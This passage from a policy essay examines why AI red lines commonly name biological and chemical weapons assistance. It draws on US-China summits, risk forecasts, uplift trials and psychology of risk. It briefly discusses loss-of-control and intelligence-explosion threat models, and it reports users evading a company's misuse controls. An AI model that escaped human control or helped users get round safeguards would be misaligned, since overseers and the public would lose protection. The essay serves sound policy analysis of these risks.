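Kratsios objected to who would make the rules, and there is no sign that he disputed the danger. Six days later, Trump signed the White House Accord, in which companies agreed to monitor biosecurity and chemical threats. The American position was consistent. The administration wanted companies to guard against AI help with weapons under American supervision, and didn't want a treaty or a UN body to require it.

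Britain took the opposite view. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the company heads were right that disaster prevention could not be left to them, and promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. The two close allies both test models for biological and chemical risks, but they disagreed about whether there should be any shared rule.

Most other leaders in New York that week were thinking about different weapons. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches to the General Assembly, up from five speeches four years earlier. The UN secretary-general warned of "killer robots", and Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine said AI might soon decide what happens on the battlefield. According to Borenstein and Peltz, one of the main questions for most leaders was whether people or machines should make life-and-death decisions.

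### The September summit

Xi arrived in Washington on the day Amodei spoke, and he and Trump had two days to consider the idea of a narrow ban. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published during the visit, urged them to start work on AI and bioweapons.

The US and China agreed on procedure instead. Under the seventh item in the Chinese list of results, printed in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, meet again in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Weapons are not mentioned in that item or in the passages on AI in Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree* (2026), which draws on both governments' statements. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue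 amid AI tensions* (2026), while the Chinese list calls them the AI dialogue.

We shouldn't read too much into one short item, since it doesn't mention any other danger either. But elsewhere on the list, the presidents were specific about both a weapon and the misuse of chemicals by private criminals. They agreed that Iran should keep its promise not to develop nuclear weapons, and they noted joint police work against new synthetic drugs and the chemicals used to make them.

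If Larkfield found that someone abroad had used its model to get a long way towards a biological weapon, the US government might warn China through the incident channel, particularly if the person was in Asia. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government has explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel would also be used only after something had gone wrong, so it is not a red line on what companies may build or release.

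### The November talks

Describing American aims on 10 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing before release could easily include tests for biological and chemical risks, since the US government already runs them, but Bessent did not mention weapons in the reported remarks. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

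Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human. AsiaOne's copy of the Reuters report, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

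China's version was vaguer. According to the foreign ministry's account, reported in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Xi called on the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. The ministry described no specific safety mechanism. At the same gathering, Trump again opposed global rules that might stifle AI.

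No outcome of the AI dialogue itself seems to be public. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry announced a first session in September, as part of trade talks. On 24 November, after the Shenzhen summit, Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) (roughly, "What the US–China AI dialogue should discuss next") still described the next session as set for that month. Abiri welcomes the incident channel as a good first step and thinks the next question is what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

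| Occasion | What the two countries agreed about AI | Weapons assistance mentioned? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | People keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Trump and Xi, September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and an incident channel | No |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | People take part in major military decisions, by the American account | No |

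Both substantive understandings in this table are about machines acting without people. Campaigners have proposed red lines on AI in nuclear command and in lethal weapons, but company frameworks and American AI laws hardly deal with either. If agreement between the US and China decided which red line was most common, one requiring human control of military force would be far more common than one against help with bioweapons.

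### James Lewis on the missing sense of threat

Three weeks before the Security Council meeting, James Lewis, a technology and security analyst, argued that calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons were "disconnected from reality". In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026), he writes that the first condition for an agreement is a shared perception of the threat. American and Soviet leaders had a common fear to build on because they remembered the Second World War and had come close to nuclear war over Cuba. He sees nothing similar for AI. China has expressed concern about AI as a weapon, but he thinks Beijing believes it can manage the risk without pausing development. He calls Russia's thinking unclear.

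The parties must also agree that they need to act together, and there must not be too many of them. Lewis would keep the UN and company leaders out of the early talks. He suspects China might negotiate mainly to slow the United States down. He recalls that China proposed thresholds in conventional arms talks that covered American weapons but not its own.

He also doubts that biological weapons are a good subject. They are unpredictable and hard to deploy, and they may infect the attacker. AI doesn't change that. Controls are awkward to design because so much of the equipment has peaceful uses. Negotiators once considered restricting breweries.

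The claim that China was unwilling to talk is partly out of date, since China agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel less than a month later. Those results are modest enough that Lewis could reasonably say they prove his point. China's governance framework is a better reply to him. It describes terrorists using AI to obtain weapons in terms that an American official could endorse, so the two governments see the threat similarly, at least on paper. But they may not fear it enough to accept limits.

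The Biological Weapons Convention doesn't fit Lewis's argument neatly. Governments agreed to it in the early 1970s without a biological equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis, after the United States had given up the weapons on its own. A state can agree to give up something it doesn't much want, and by that standard a ban on AI help for terrorists should be easy. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty and cheated, as Lewis would expect with so little shared fear behind it.

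His remarks on how hard biological weapons are to use apply best to governments, which have better weapons and can be punished, and less well to a small group that doesn't mind infecting itself. Most AI red lines on weapons are about such people.

Lewis is writing about formal agreements between great powers, whose obligations each side would want to verify. A scientist, a company or a single legislature can write a red line without China's consent. His argument therefore better explains why no treaty contains the weapons line than why so many voluntary texts do.

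### Nathan Paxton on mutual suspicion

Nathan Paxton, a biosecurity specialist at NTI, worries more about what the US and Chinese governments think of each other than about what AI can do. He draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders act more on how they interpret ambiguous signals than on objective facts, that they generally assume the worst, and that suspicion in one area spreads to others.

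Applied to AI, the argument is that Americans from the Republican senator Ted Cruz to Amodei want to keep America's lead and exclude China from the gains, while prominent people also warn that the same technology could end humanity. Chinese leaders may reasonably find that combination threatening, whatever Washington tells them. They might then conclude that the United States is more likely to want a biological weapon, and take precautions that look just as threatening to Americans. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which each side's defensive steps frighten the other and both end up in an arms race.

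The problem is worse in biology because it is so hard to tell what equipment and experiments are for. Paxton describes how Anthropic tried to judge the intentions of users whose work might support a weapon by combining technical signs with context, including the country they were in and how credible their institution was. That may be sensible for a company, but a Chinese official could easily see it as treating Chinese scientists as suspects.

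In September 2026, Amodei was asking all countries to agree to ban AI-made biological weapons. By Paxton's account, he was also among those who wanted to keep China behind. He may sincerely hold both positions, but a Chinese diplomat might still wonder whether the ban was meant to protect everyone or to give an American company a say over Chinese models.

Paxton claims only that China might change its view of American intentions, not that it has, and Jervis's theory gives no way to estimate how likely that is. But the two governments do suspect each other. The US State Department has questioned in its compliance reports whether China complies with the Biological Weapons Convention, and Chinese officials have for years demanded answers about American military laboratories.

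One reply is that suspicion makes talks on this subject more useful, and Paxton, who wanted Trump and Xi to begin them, would presumably agree. Another is that his argument is about states arming against each other, whereas both governments share an interest in stopping a private person from making a weapon. They already cooperate on that basis against the drug trade. At the summit where they left weapons out of the AI item, China and the United States reported joint cases against people who trade in new synthetic drugs and their chemical ingredients, and the United States welcomed China's export controls on two more chemicals used to make fentanyl.

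## How large the harm could be, and what was known when the lines were drawn

Most red lines on weapons are aimed at private attackers, who have so far killed very few people with germs or toxic chemicals. People who defend these red lines by the scale of the harm are worried about an attack that starts an epidemic. Some forecasters have tried to estimate that risk. We can also check whether anyone had shown that AI made such an attack easier by the time drafters first included it in their proposals.

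### Past pandemics and past attacks

| Event | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Influenza pandemic, 1918–1920 | About 50 million |
| COVID-19, 2020 and 2021 | About 15 million |
| Nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway, 1995 | 14 |
| Nerve-agent attack in Matsumoto, Japan, 1994 | 8 |
| Anthrax letters in the United States, 2001 | 5 |
| Deliberate food poisoning in Oregon, 1984 | None, though about 750 people fell ill |

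The influenza figure is a common estimate, and others differ by tens of millions. The COVID-19 figure, about a million times the toll of the Tokyo attack, is the World Health Organization's estimate and includes deaths that official counts missed.

Aum Shinrikyo, the sect behind both Japanese attacks, had trained scientists and plenty of money. It also tried to make biological weapons, but apparently killed no one with them. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from an experienced scientist at an American army laboratory. The hijackers of September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people without chemical or biological weapons.

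Judged by past attacks alone, a red line against help with bombs would make more sense than one against help with pathogens. The argument from scale rests instead on a tail risk, an outcome that is very unlikely but so bad that it accounts for most of the expected harm. A contagious disease could kill people the attacker never went near. No terrorist is known to have caused an epidemic like that, so we can't estimate from past attacks how likely one is.

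Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, shows how much the potential harm from a disease depends on whether it spreads between people. In 2023, bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden at once. Panjabi said to wait, because officials had agreed beforehand that the trigger would be sustained spread between people. The two infections were a local tragedy, but a virus that spread easily between people could have killed millions.

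### What experts expect

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) ran the largest survey of experts on this risk, reported in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. They asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028.

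In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing at least 100,000 people at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems on a written test. Even if every such epidemic killed only 100,000 people, the increase would raise the expected toll from 300 deaths a year to 1,500.

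In another scenario, AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, and the median estimate rose to 1.25%. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders.

Some participants came from biosecurity think tanks and workshops on AI and biology, where people probably worry about this danger more than most biologists do. But the superforecasters gave similar answers, so this can't explain the whole result.

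Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The institute then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already matched them in April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers would put the risk at 1.5%. But after hearing this, some of them might have decided that the test was a poorer guide to danger than they had assumed.

### A worked estimate

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, models only the risk from lone attackers and very small groups who try to start an epidemic. The model combines guesses about how many people could make a virus, how many would try in a given year, how often an attempt would start an epidemic, and how many people would then die.

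Without further help from AI, these guesses give a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic each year. Righetti assumes that one would kill about 2.5 million people. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm:

0.15% × 2,500,000 = 3,750 deaths a year

Now suppose that AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped attackers with their plans. The yearly chance would rise to about 1%:

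1% × 2,500,000 = 25,000 deaths a year

Righetti's own totals are lower, at 2,000 and 14,000. Each is the median of many runs of the calculation, with every input drawn from a range. A few extremely deadly outcomes probably raise the average number of deaths well above the median.

The estimates of expected deaths depend heavily on guesses. Righetti thinks an epidemic might kill between 100,000 and 10 million people. With the annual chance of an epidemic held at 1%, that range gives 1,000 to 100,000 expected deaths a year. Varying all the inputs together gives a range of 1,200 to 305,000 for the AI scenario.

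The sevenfold increase between the two scenarios is more stable than either total, because a wrong guess about deaths would change both totals by the same proportion. Six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed the work estimated a fourfold increase, from 2,000 expected deaths to 8,000.

Deaths from an outbreak would come all at once, perhaps by the million, and no government could be sure of containing it. That is the better reason to give this danger a red line. Expected deaths alone would be a weak one, because even 14,000 a year would be only about 1% of the number of people who die on the world's roads.

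### Whether the evidence or the red line came first

Weapons assistance became a standard entry in AI policy texts between July 2023, when companies made their commitments to the White House, and May 2024, when ministers signed the Seoul statement. At the start of that period, nobody seems to have published a controlled study of uplift. The evidence available to drafters was companies' own tests, expert testimony and a few demonstrations, including a classroom exercise without a control group.

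The first two controlled studies came out in January 2024. In RAND's study, as described by Gupta and colleagues, 15 teams planned a biological attack. Some had only the internet, while others could also use a language model from the summer of 2023. The model made no statistically significant difference to how workable the plans were. OpenAI's study gave biology tasks to 50 experts and 50 students, half of whom could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Those with GPT-4 did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

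The Beijing scientists made weapons assistance a red line two months later.

| Date | Text that names weapons | Controlled results already public |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Company commitments to the White House | None known |
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order; scientists' Oxford statement | None known |
| March 2024 | Scientists' Beijing statement | RAND and OpenAI, no significant uplift |
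| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | The same two studies |
| September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | Substantial uplift in a trial by Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Scientists' London statement | Large gains on computer tasks, but no significant gain in the main laboratory trial |

Drafters had no measured uplift to cite, so it can't be why they put weapons on the list. This is compatible with the scale explanation, since people who fear millions of deaths may not want to wait for proof. A limit is also most useful if it exists before the capability does. Biden's order, for example, defined the danger and commissioned studies of it in the same document. But drafters who were following a treaty, handing work to an existing office or picturing a vivid disaster wouldn't have needed trial results either, so the timing doesn't favour scale over those explanations.

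The two early studies don't show that the drafters were wrong. Small studies can easily miss a real effect, and the drafters were setting limits for future models.

### The trials of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's trial, published in 2025, was the first well-known trial with a clearly positive result. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models without the relevant safeguards helped substantially more than the internet alone with harmless tasks that stood in for the work of acquiring a biological weapon.

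The largest public trial in a working laboratory had a different result. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on safe tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use leading AI models with their safety filters switched off.

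Four of the people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of those without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could not have detected a modest effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results for all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI also got further through the work at 21 of 22 stages. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

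If Larkfield, the invented company, had got these results for its own model, its duty to stop would not have applied.

Novices gained much more from AI on computer-based tasks, which didn't require them to handle living samples. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. The exception was a long written virology exercise, on which novices with and without AI scored about the same.

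Gupta and colleagues ran the largest of these studies at Amazon in 2026, with 527 participants. They asked people with a little relevant education to plan attacks with one of the four kinds of CBRN weapon, and had specialists grade the plans without knowing who had used AI. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant and equal at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revisions of old ones. The improvement from using the model met this threshold only for radiological plans, and no longer did after Amazon added safeguards.

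If drafters had used this study to choose which weapons to name, they would have included the dirty bomb and left out pathogens. But nobody carried out the plans, so the grades measure what specialists thought would work.

The laboratory result surprised people who study the subject. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict it. The median forecast was that 27% of the people with AI would finish, about five times the true figure. Virologists expected 40% and superforecasters 16%. Experts in the earlier survey had underestimated how soon AI would do well on a difficult virology test, but here they overestimated how much it would help a beginner in the laboratory.

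These forecasters also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half ranged from 0.005% to 1%. The estimates cover laboratory accidents as well as terrorism.

After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 didn't change it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. Most of them evidently hadn't based their concern on a particular level of uplift. Their answers put the median at only 0.7% even if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

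The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written before the laboratory trial came out, calls the evidence of real-world uplift "mixed". It says newer studies suggest that AI helps substantially more than the internet alone, but that larger studies are needed to confirm this. Such studies are harder to run because researchers who test too realistically or publish too much could break national security laws or even the weapons conventions.

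The laboratory trial is also an outdated guide to what AI can do, because its models are more than a year old and newer ones are far more capable. In August 2026, Steph Guerra, the lead author of a RAND report on safeguards, told Axios that AI was advancing very fast in biology but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Panjabi similarly distinguishes designing a pathogen from making one, which still requires DNA, equipment and a laboratory. In October 2026, Panjabi thought AI had not removed those barriers.

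### Misuse that companies have reported

Two companies published cases of possible biological misuse in September 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them meant harm, but it banned the accounts it had identified. It believes the cases show that researchers connected with hostile states are evading its controls to use its models for work that could serve either medicine or weapons. It says they are not evidence of an imminent biological threat that Claude is making worse.

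Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to such states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports a case that sounds closer to what drafters had feared. NTI describes it as a single incident in which a user tried to create a guide to developing a bioweapon. One attempt at writing a guide is weak evidence of whether the person could have made anything.

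These reports came more than two years after the Beijing and Seoul texts, so they could not have influenced those texts. The usual argument for the red line is about novices gaining abilities they lack, but the users in Anthropic's cases were trained scientists who wanted the model to speed up their research.

The same Anthropic report describes cyberattacks with real victims, including one in which a suspected Russian spy took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government. Company frameworks cover cyberattacks and biological weapons about equally often. If red lines were based on observed harm, the frameworks would cover cyberattacks much more often. This suggests that companies give weight to harm that hasn't happened yet, which is some support for the scale explanation.

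### Chemical weapons

Chemical weapons usually share a red line with biological ones, although they can't cause a pandemic. Poison does not reproduce, so an attacker who wants to kill more people needs more of it and a way to spread it. The deadliest chemical attack on civilians was the Iraqi government's 1988 attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja. It killed up to 5,000 people, a twentieth of the minimum death toll in the forecasting surveys, even though the attackers had an air force.

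Chemical weapons easily meet a lower standard for catastrophic harm. California's law sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and Gupta and colleagues used scenarios with at least 100 casualties. The Tokyo attack injured thousands. Ordinary weapons can meet the lower standard too, as when a gunman killed 60 people in Las Vegas in 2017, but few AI red lines mention guns.

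The argument from scale therefore has a problem whichever standard drafters use. Chemical weapons don't belong beside pathogens if a catastrophe means millions of deaths, and there is no obvious reason to leave out guns and bombs if it means dozens. Drafters probably kept chemical weapons for other reasons, such as the treaty that bans them and the offices that deal with both threats. Stronger evidence can't have been the reason, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have studied chemical risks less than biological ones.

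Scale does seem to matter in a few texts. The London scientists' text and the Global Call's opening text mention biology or pandemics but not chemical weapons. Company frameworks also cover chemical weapons slightly less often than biological ones. This difference fits the scale explanation, but it is tiny compared with the difference in how many people each type of weapon could kill.

### Loss of control

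Some researchers fear far greater harm from loss of control. Paxton, writing for NTI, refers to claims that advanced AI has a 10% to 25% chance of ending humanity. Those figures have far less evidence behind them than Righetti's, since nobody has data on anything similar. But even a one in 10,000 chance of extinction in a given year would mean about 820,000 expected deaths, nearly 60 times Righetti's middle figure for a bioterrorist with AI.

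Forecasters had compared these dangers before drafters began writing red lines. In a tournament held from June to October 2022, 169 forecasters, including 80 experts, estimated the chances of various disasters. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, both the experts and the superforecasters thought biological risks were less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. The categories may overlap, since an AI system out of control could conceivably use a pathogen, but drafters who chose red lines from these forecasts would have put loss of control ahead of biological weapons.

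The people who draft treaties against superintelligence did so, but companies and governments mostly didn't. They may have given the larger danger less weight because they found a machine that escapes human control less believable than a terrorist with a pathogen. That would be reasonable, but it would mean they weighed how credible each danger seemed as well as how many people it could kill.

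## Whether the harm is easier to imagine than others

Most people can picture a terrorist with a deadly germ, but an AI system slipping out of human control is harder to picture, and experts disagree about how that would happen. Two findings from psychology suggest how this difference could have led people to include biological and chemical weapons on so many lists.

### Availability and dread

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed in *Availability* that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They asked 152 people whether the letters K, L, N, R and V each appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. Words that start with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place, such as "ask".

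In another experiment, people heard a list of 19 famous names of one sex and 20 less famous names of the other. The famous names were women's on some lists and men's on others. When the researchers asked 99 listeners whether they had heard more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

How easily something comes to mind is usually a sensible guide to how common it is, because common things are easier to remember. It misleads people when things are memorable for other reasons, such as fame or news coverage. *Availability*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, describes a 1978 study in which people thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, and that homicide was more common than suicide. Disease actually killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, and suicide was twice as common as homicide.

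Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge the likelihood of an event that has never happened by how easily they can construct a story that leads to it. A film about an accidental nuclear war might make such a war seem likelier for a while, and one compelling story might make it harder to think of others. This part of their paper bears most directly on AI, but they did not test it.

The second finding comes from the late 1970s, when Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to rate the risk of 30 hazards. Both groups rated nuclear power as the riskiest, even though they expected it to kill the fewest people in an ordinary year. They saw it as involuntary, uncontrollable, unfamiliar and potentially catastrophic. How much people dreaded a hazard and how likely they thought an accident was to be fatal explained their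 ratings much better than expected deaths alone.

In *Perception of risk* (1987), a review of this research, Slovic did not treat the public's answers as simple mistakes. People may reasonably object more to a risk they can't choose or control. But a government that followed their fears would spend more on reducing some dangers than the number of deaths could justify.

Availability would lead drafters of AI policy to favour dangers that resemble a recent event or make a simple story, and dread would lead them to favour dangers that are invisible, catastrophic and hard to control. A pathogen fits both descriptions, but so do other dangers. People can easily imagine a computer launching nuclear missiles, and films have shown murderous robots for decades.

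Dread also doesn't seem to explain how companies treat nuclear weapons. Slovic's volunteers dreaded nuclear power, and nuclear weapons are presumably at least as frightening, yet only half of the twelve company frameworks that METR compared cover them, while nearly all cover biological weapons. Availability is a poor explanation for how companies treat manipulation. Most people have seen or heard about AI fakes, but only two of the frameworks cover manipulation.

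### What policymakers had seen by 2023

Policymakers in 2023 had just lived through a pandemic. The World Health Organization ended its global emergency over COVID-19 that May, two months before American companies promised the White House they would test their models for biological risks. Tversky and Kahneman quote a 1962 study of flood-plain managers, which found that recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses the managers thought worth worrying about. COVID-19 would have raised that limit for disease, but nobody had experienced a comparable disaster caused by AI.

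Two demonstrations had also linked AI to weapons. In the 2022 exercise, researchers used drug-discovery software to find toxic molecules. In June 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a class in which students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots about ways to cause a pandemic and got some relevant answers. Nobody made anything dangerous in either case, and the MIT class couldn't measure uplift because it had no control group.

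The third episode was a Senate hearing on 25 July 2023. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them. He listed bias, privacy and misinformation as short-term risks. He expected misuse of science, especially biology, in two to three years. In the long term, he thought autonomous systems might threaten humanity as a whole.

He asked the senators to focus on the middle group. Anthropic had spent six months studying biological misuse with outside specialists, and had found that its models could fill in some of the difficult steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". If progress continued, he saw a substantial risk that models without safeguards would fill in the rest within two to three years. He gave no figures from the study. Trials since then have given the forecast mixed support.

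Amodei also explained why he didn't start with the long-term danger, although he took it seriously. He wrote that its "abstract and distant nature" made it hard to approach through policy, and that it might be best to begin with more imminent risks that would "serve as practice". This is the clearest statement by anyone involved that a danger's abstractness affected what they asked governments to do. But he also gave the senators another reason, that biological misuse combined "imminence and severity", and being imminent is different from being easy to imagine.

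### Which picture the senators took away

Reuters put the biological warning in its headline, *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023). The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), gives a more mixed impression.

The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said the word he kept hearing from the public about AI was "scary". He said people focused on the "science fiction image" of an out-of-control device that copied itself and might create pandemic viruses. As he described it, the public pictured a loss of control, with disease as one possible result.

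Other senators had different fears. Josh Hawley's "true nightmare" was a world in which a few corporations controlled AI and behaved like governments. Amy Klobuchar was most interested in fake election advertising, and Blumenthal's first question to all three witnesses was about elections.

Stuart Russell illustrated loss of control for the committee by comparing humanity's response to early warnings about intelligent machines with an out-of-office reply to aliens who had emailed to announce their arrival. Blumenthal used the same image a few minutes later. A good speaker, at least, can evidently make loss of control vivid for a politician. But Russell's image conveyed urgency without showing how a machine would take over, while Amodei's story had a person, a goal and a missing piece of knowledge that AI could supply.

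### Whether the policy texts cite these episodes

The companies' commitments to the White House, Biden's executive order, the scientists' Beijing statement and the Seoul ministers' statement cite neither demonstration. The last three came after Amodei's testimony but don't cite it either. Texts of this kind rarely cite research, so the drafters may still have known about it. Campaigners did use the material. The Future of Life Institute, for example, describes the drug-discovery case on its page about chemical and biological weapons.

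OpenAI's report on testing GPT-4 for weapons assistance came out three months before the MIT paper, so the paper could not have influenced it. Amodei's testimony also came too late to influence the companies' commitments, which the White House had published four days earlier. But Anthropic was one of those companies, and Amodei told the senators that it had recently briefed government officials, all of whom found the results "disquieting". Those private briefings could have influenced the commitments.

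The 2022 drug-discovery demonstration is a poor match for the later texts. It involved chemicals, and professionals ran the software. The concerns in Biden's order were mainly about biology and about AI lowering the barrier for people without expertise, which is much closer to the MIT class and to Amodei's warning. If a demonstration helped the drafters imagine the harm, it was probably not the 2022 one.

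### Why Karnofsky used weapons as his example

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea behind company safety frameworks, explains his reasoning in two papers for the Carnegie Endowment. In the second, he observes that the companies had published thresholds without explaining how they chose them.

The first paper, Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer of September 2024, works through its example of a novice with an AI adviser from start to finish. Karnofsky calls AI help with chemical and biological weapons a "commonly discussed risk" and says he wanted a relatively clear example, without the commercial and legal aims that shape a company's own policy. Citing RAND's early study, he thought models probably couldn't provide such help yet, so existing capability was not his reason for choosing the example.

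A clear example is easy to imagine, which supports the explanation at least for why weapons appear so often in introductions to the subject. Readers may then remember the example better than the general method and reuse it in their own proposals.

Karnofsky also had an argument about the danger itself. Few people know how to make such a weapon, and very few of those would want to. This scarcity of expertise protects everyone else, and a widely available AI adviser could remove that protection. The argument doesn't depend on the harm being easy to imagine, since it would apply equally to a dull subject where only the rarity of a skill kept ill-intentioned people from causing a catastrophe.

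He could describe the situation unusually precisely. In his illustration, the attacker has a college education but no relevant expertise, and has perhaps $50,000 and six months. The trigger is an AI model that gives this person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. Critics can dispute any of these numbers.

For the second paper, in December 2024, Karnofsky and his collaborators talked to company staff, the American and British AI safety institutes and subject specialists, and made rough estimates of damage. He warns that nobody had yet published an in-depth analysis of any of the threats. The first two of his six proposed triggers concern chemical and biological weapons.

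The COVID-19 pandemic made it easier to estimate the damage weapons could do. It had cost the world economy trillions of dollars, so Karnofsky considered damage on that scale plausible. He had less evidence to base his other estimates on. His main example of a costly cyberattack, the NotPetya malware of 2017, did an estimated $10 billion in damage. For persuasion, he found it difficult to say how much manipulating an election would cost.

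COVID-19 left vivid memories, but it also provided data on the harm an epidemic can do. An analyst who uses that data to estimate the harm from an epidemic isn't making the same mistake as someone who overestimates how many words begin with K because they come to mind easily. Still, relying on past losses can skew attention toward familiar dangers just as vivid memories can, because a danger that has never happened has no losses to cite.

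Karnofsky's approach also excluded some familiar harms for reasons unrelated to how vivid they are. The Carnegie Endowment primer says that if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. In the second paper, Karnofsky gives the example of fraud. If a new model were very good at it, banks could respond to the first cases by improving their detection, perhaps with the same kind of AI, but once an engineered epidemic had begun, there might be no time to adapt. Job losses would presumably be excluded too, because they happen gradually.

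### Self-improvement is harder to picture

The last of Karnofsky's six triggers is AI that can do the work of a leading company's research teams or otherwise speed up AI progress dramatically. Many researchers take this danger very seriously but have trouble saying what it would look like.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The fear is that AI systems would design better AI systems, which would design even better ones, until people could no longer keep up. One company scientist compared it to an event horizon, the boundary of a black hole that nobody can see past.

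These researchers, at least, found some dangers frightening even though they were hard to picture. But they were not a representative sample. The team invited 182 people, most of whom did not take part, and found ten of the 25 researchers through personal contacts and recommendations.

The participants were divided over whether red lines were a good idea. Participant 24, a forecasting researcher at a nonprofit, said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes from the abstract intelligence explosion risk".

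Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, promised to stop work when a model scored 90% on a set of AI research tasks. Anyone could check the score, but a model might reach it by doing short exercises well and still be unable to run a research project. Another might score only 80% yet double the speed of Larkfield's research. If the company instead promised to stop before AI "improves itself", the promise would cover what people fear, but nobody would know when it applied. One participant pointed out that even ordinary software that optimises other software could count as self-improvement.

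Other participants objected to the timing. One thought a line could obstruct useful work if drawn too early and would be useless if drawn too late. Another expected that AI might reach a threshold set today without much happening, making the threshold look silly. Several would rather make companies report their progress than set a fixed limit.

Weapons assistance has some of the same problems. AI matched expert virologists on a written test, yet in the main laboratory trial it gave novices no significant advantage, so a red line based on the written test would also have missed what people feared. But the feared outcome is at least definite, because someone either makes a weapon or doesn't. Researchers can design a safe task that resembles making one, whereas it is difficult to think of a small, safe version of an intelligence explosion.

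This suggests that ease of imagining affects what people can write down more than what they fear. The effect is modest, because self-improvement is on the lists even though it is hard to imagine. The scientists in Beijing put it in their first red line, and eight of the twelve company frameworks METR reviewed cover automated AI research or loss of control.

### What the public fears

If weapons are the easiest AI danger to picture, voters should worry about them more than about other dangers. In recent American polls, people talk mostly about work:

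- Gallup (2026) found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next decade.
- The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults concerned about AI* (2026). TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* reports that 71% expected fewer jobs, up from 64% in 2024.
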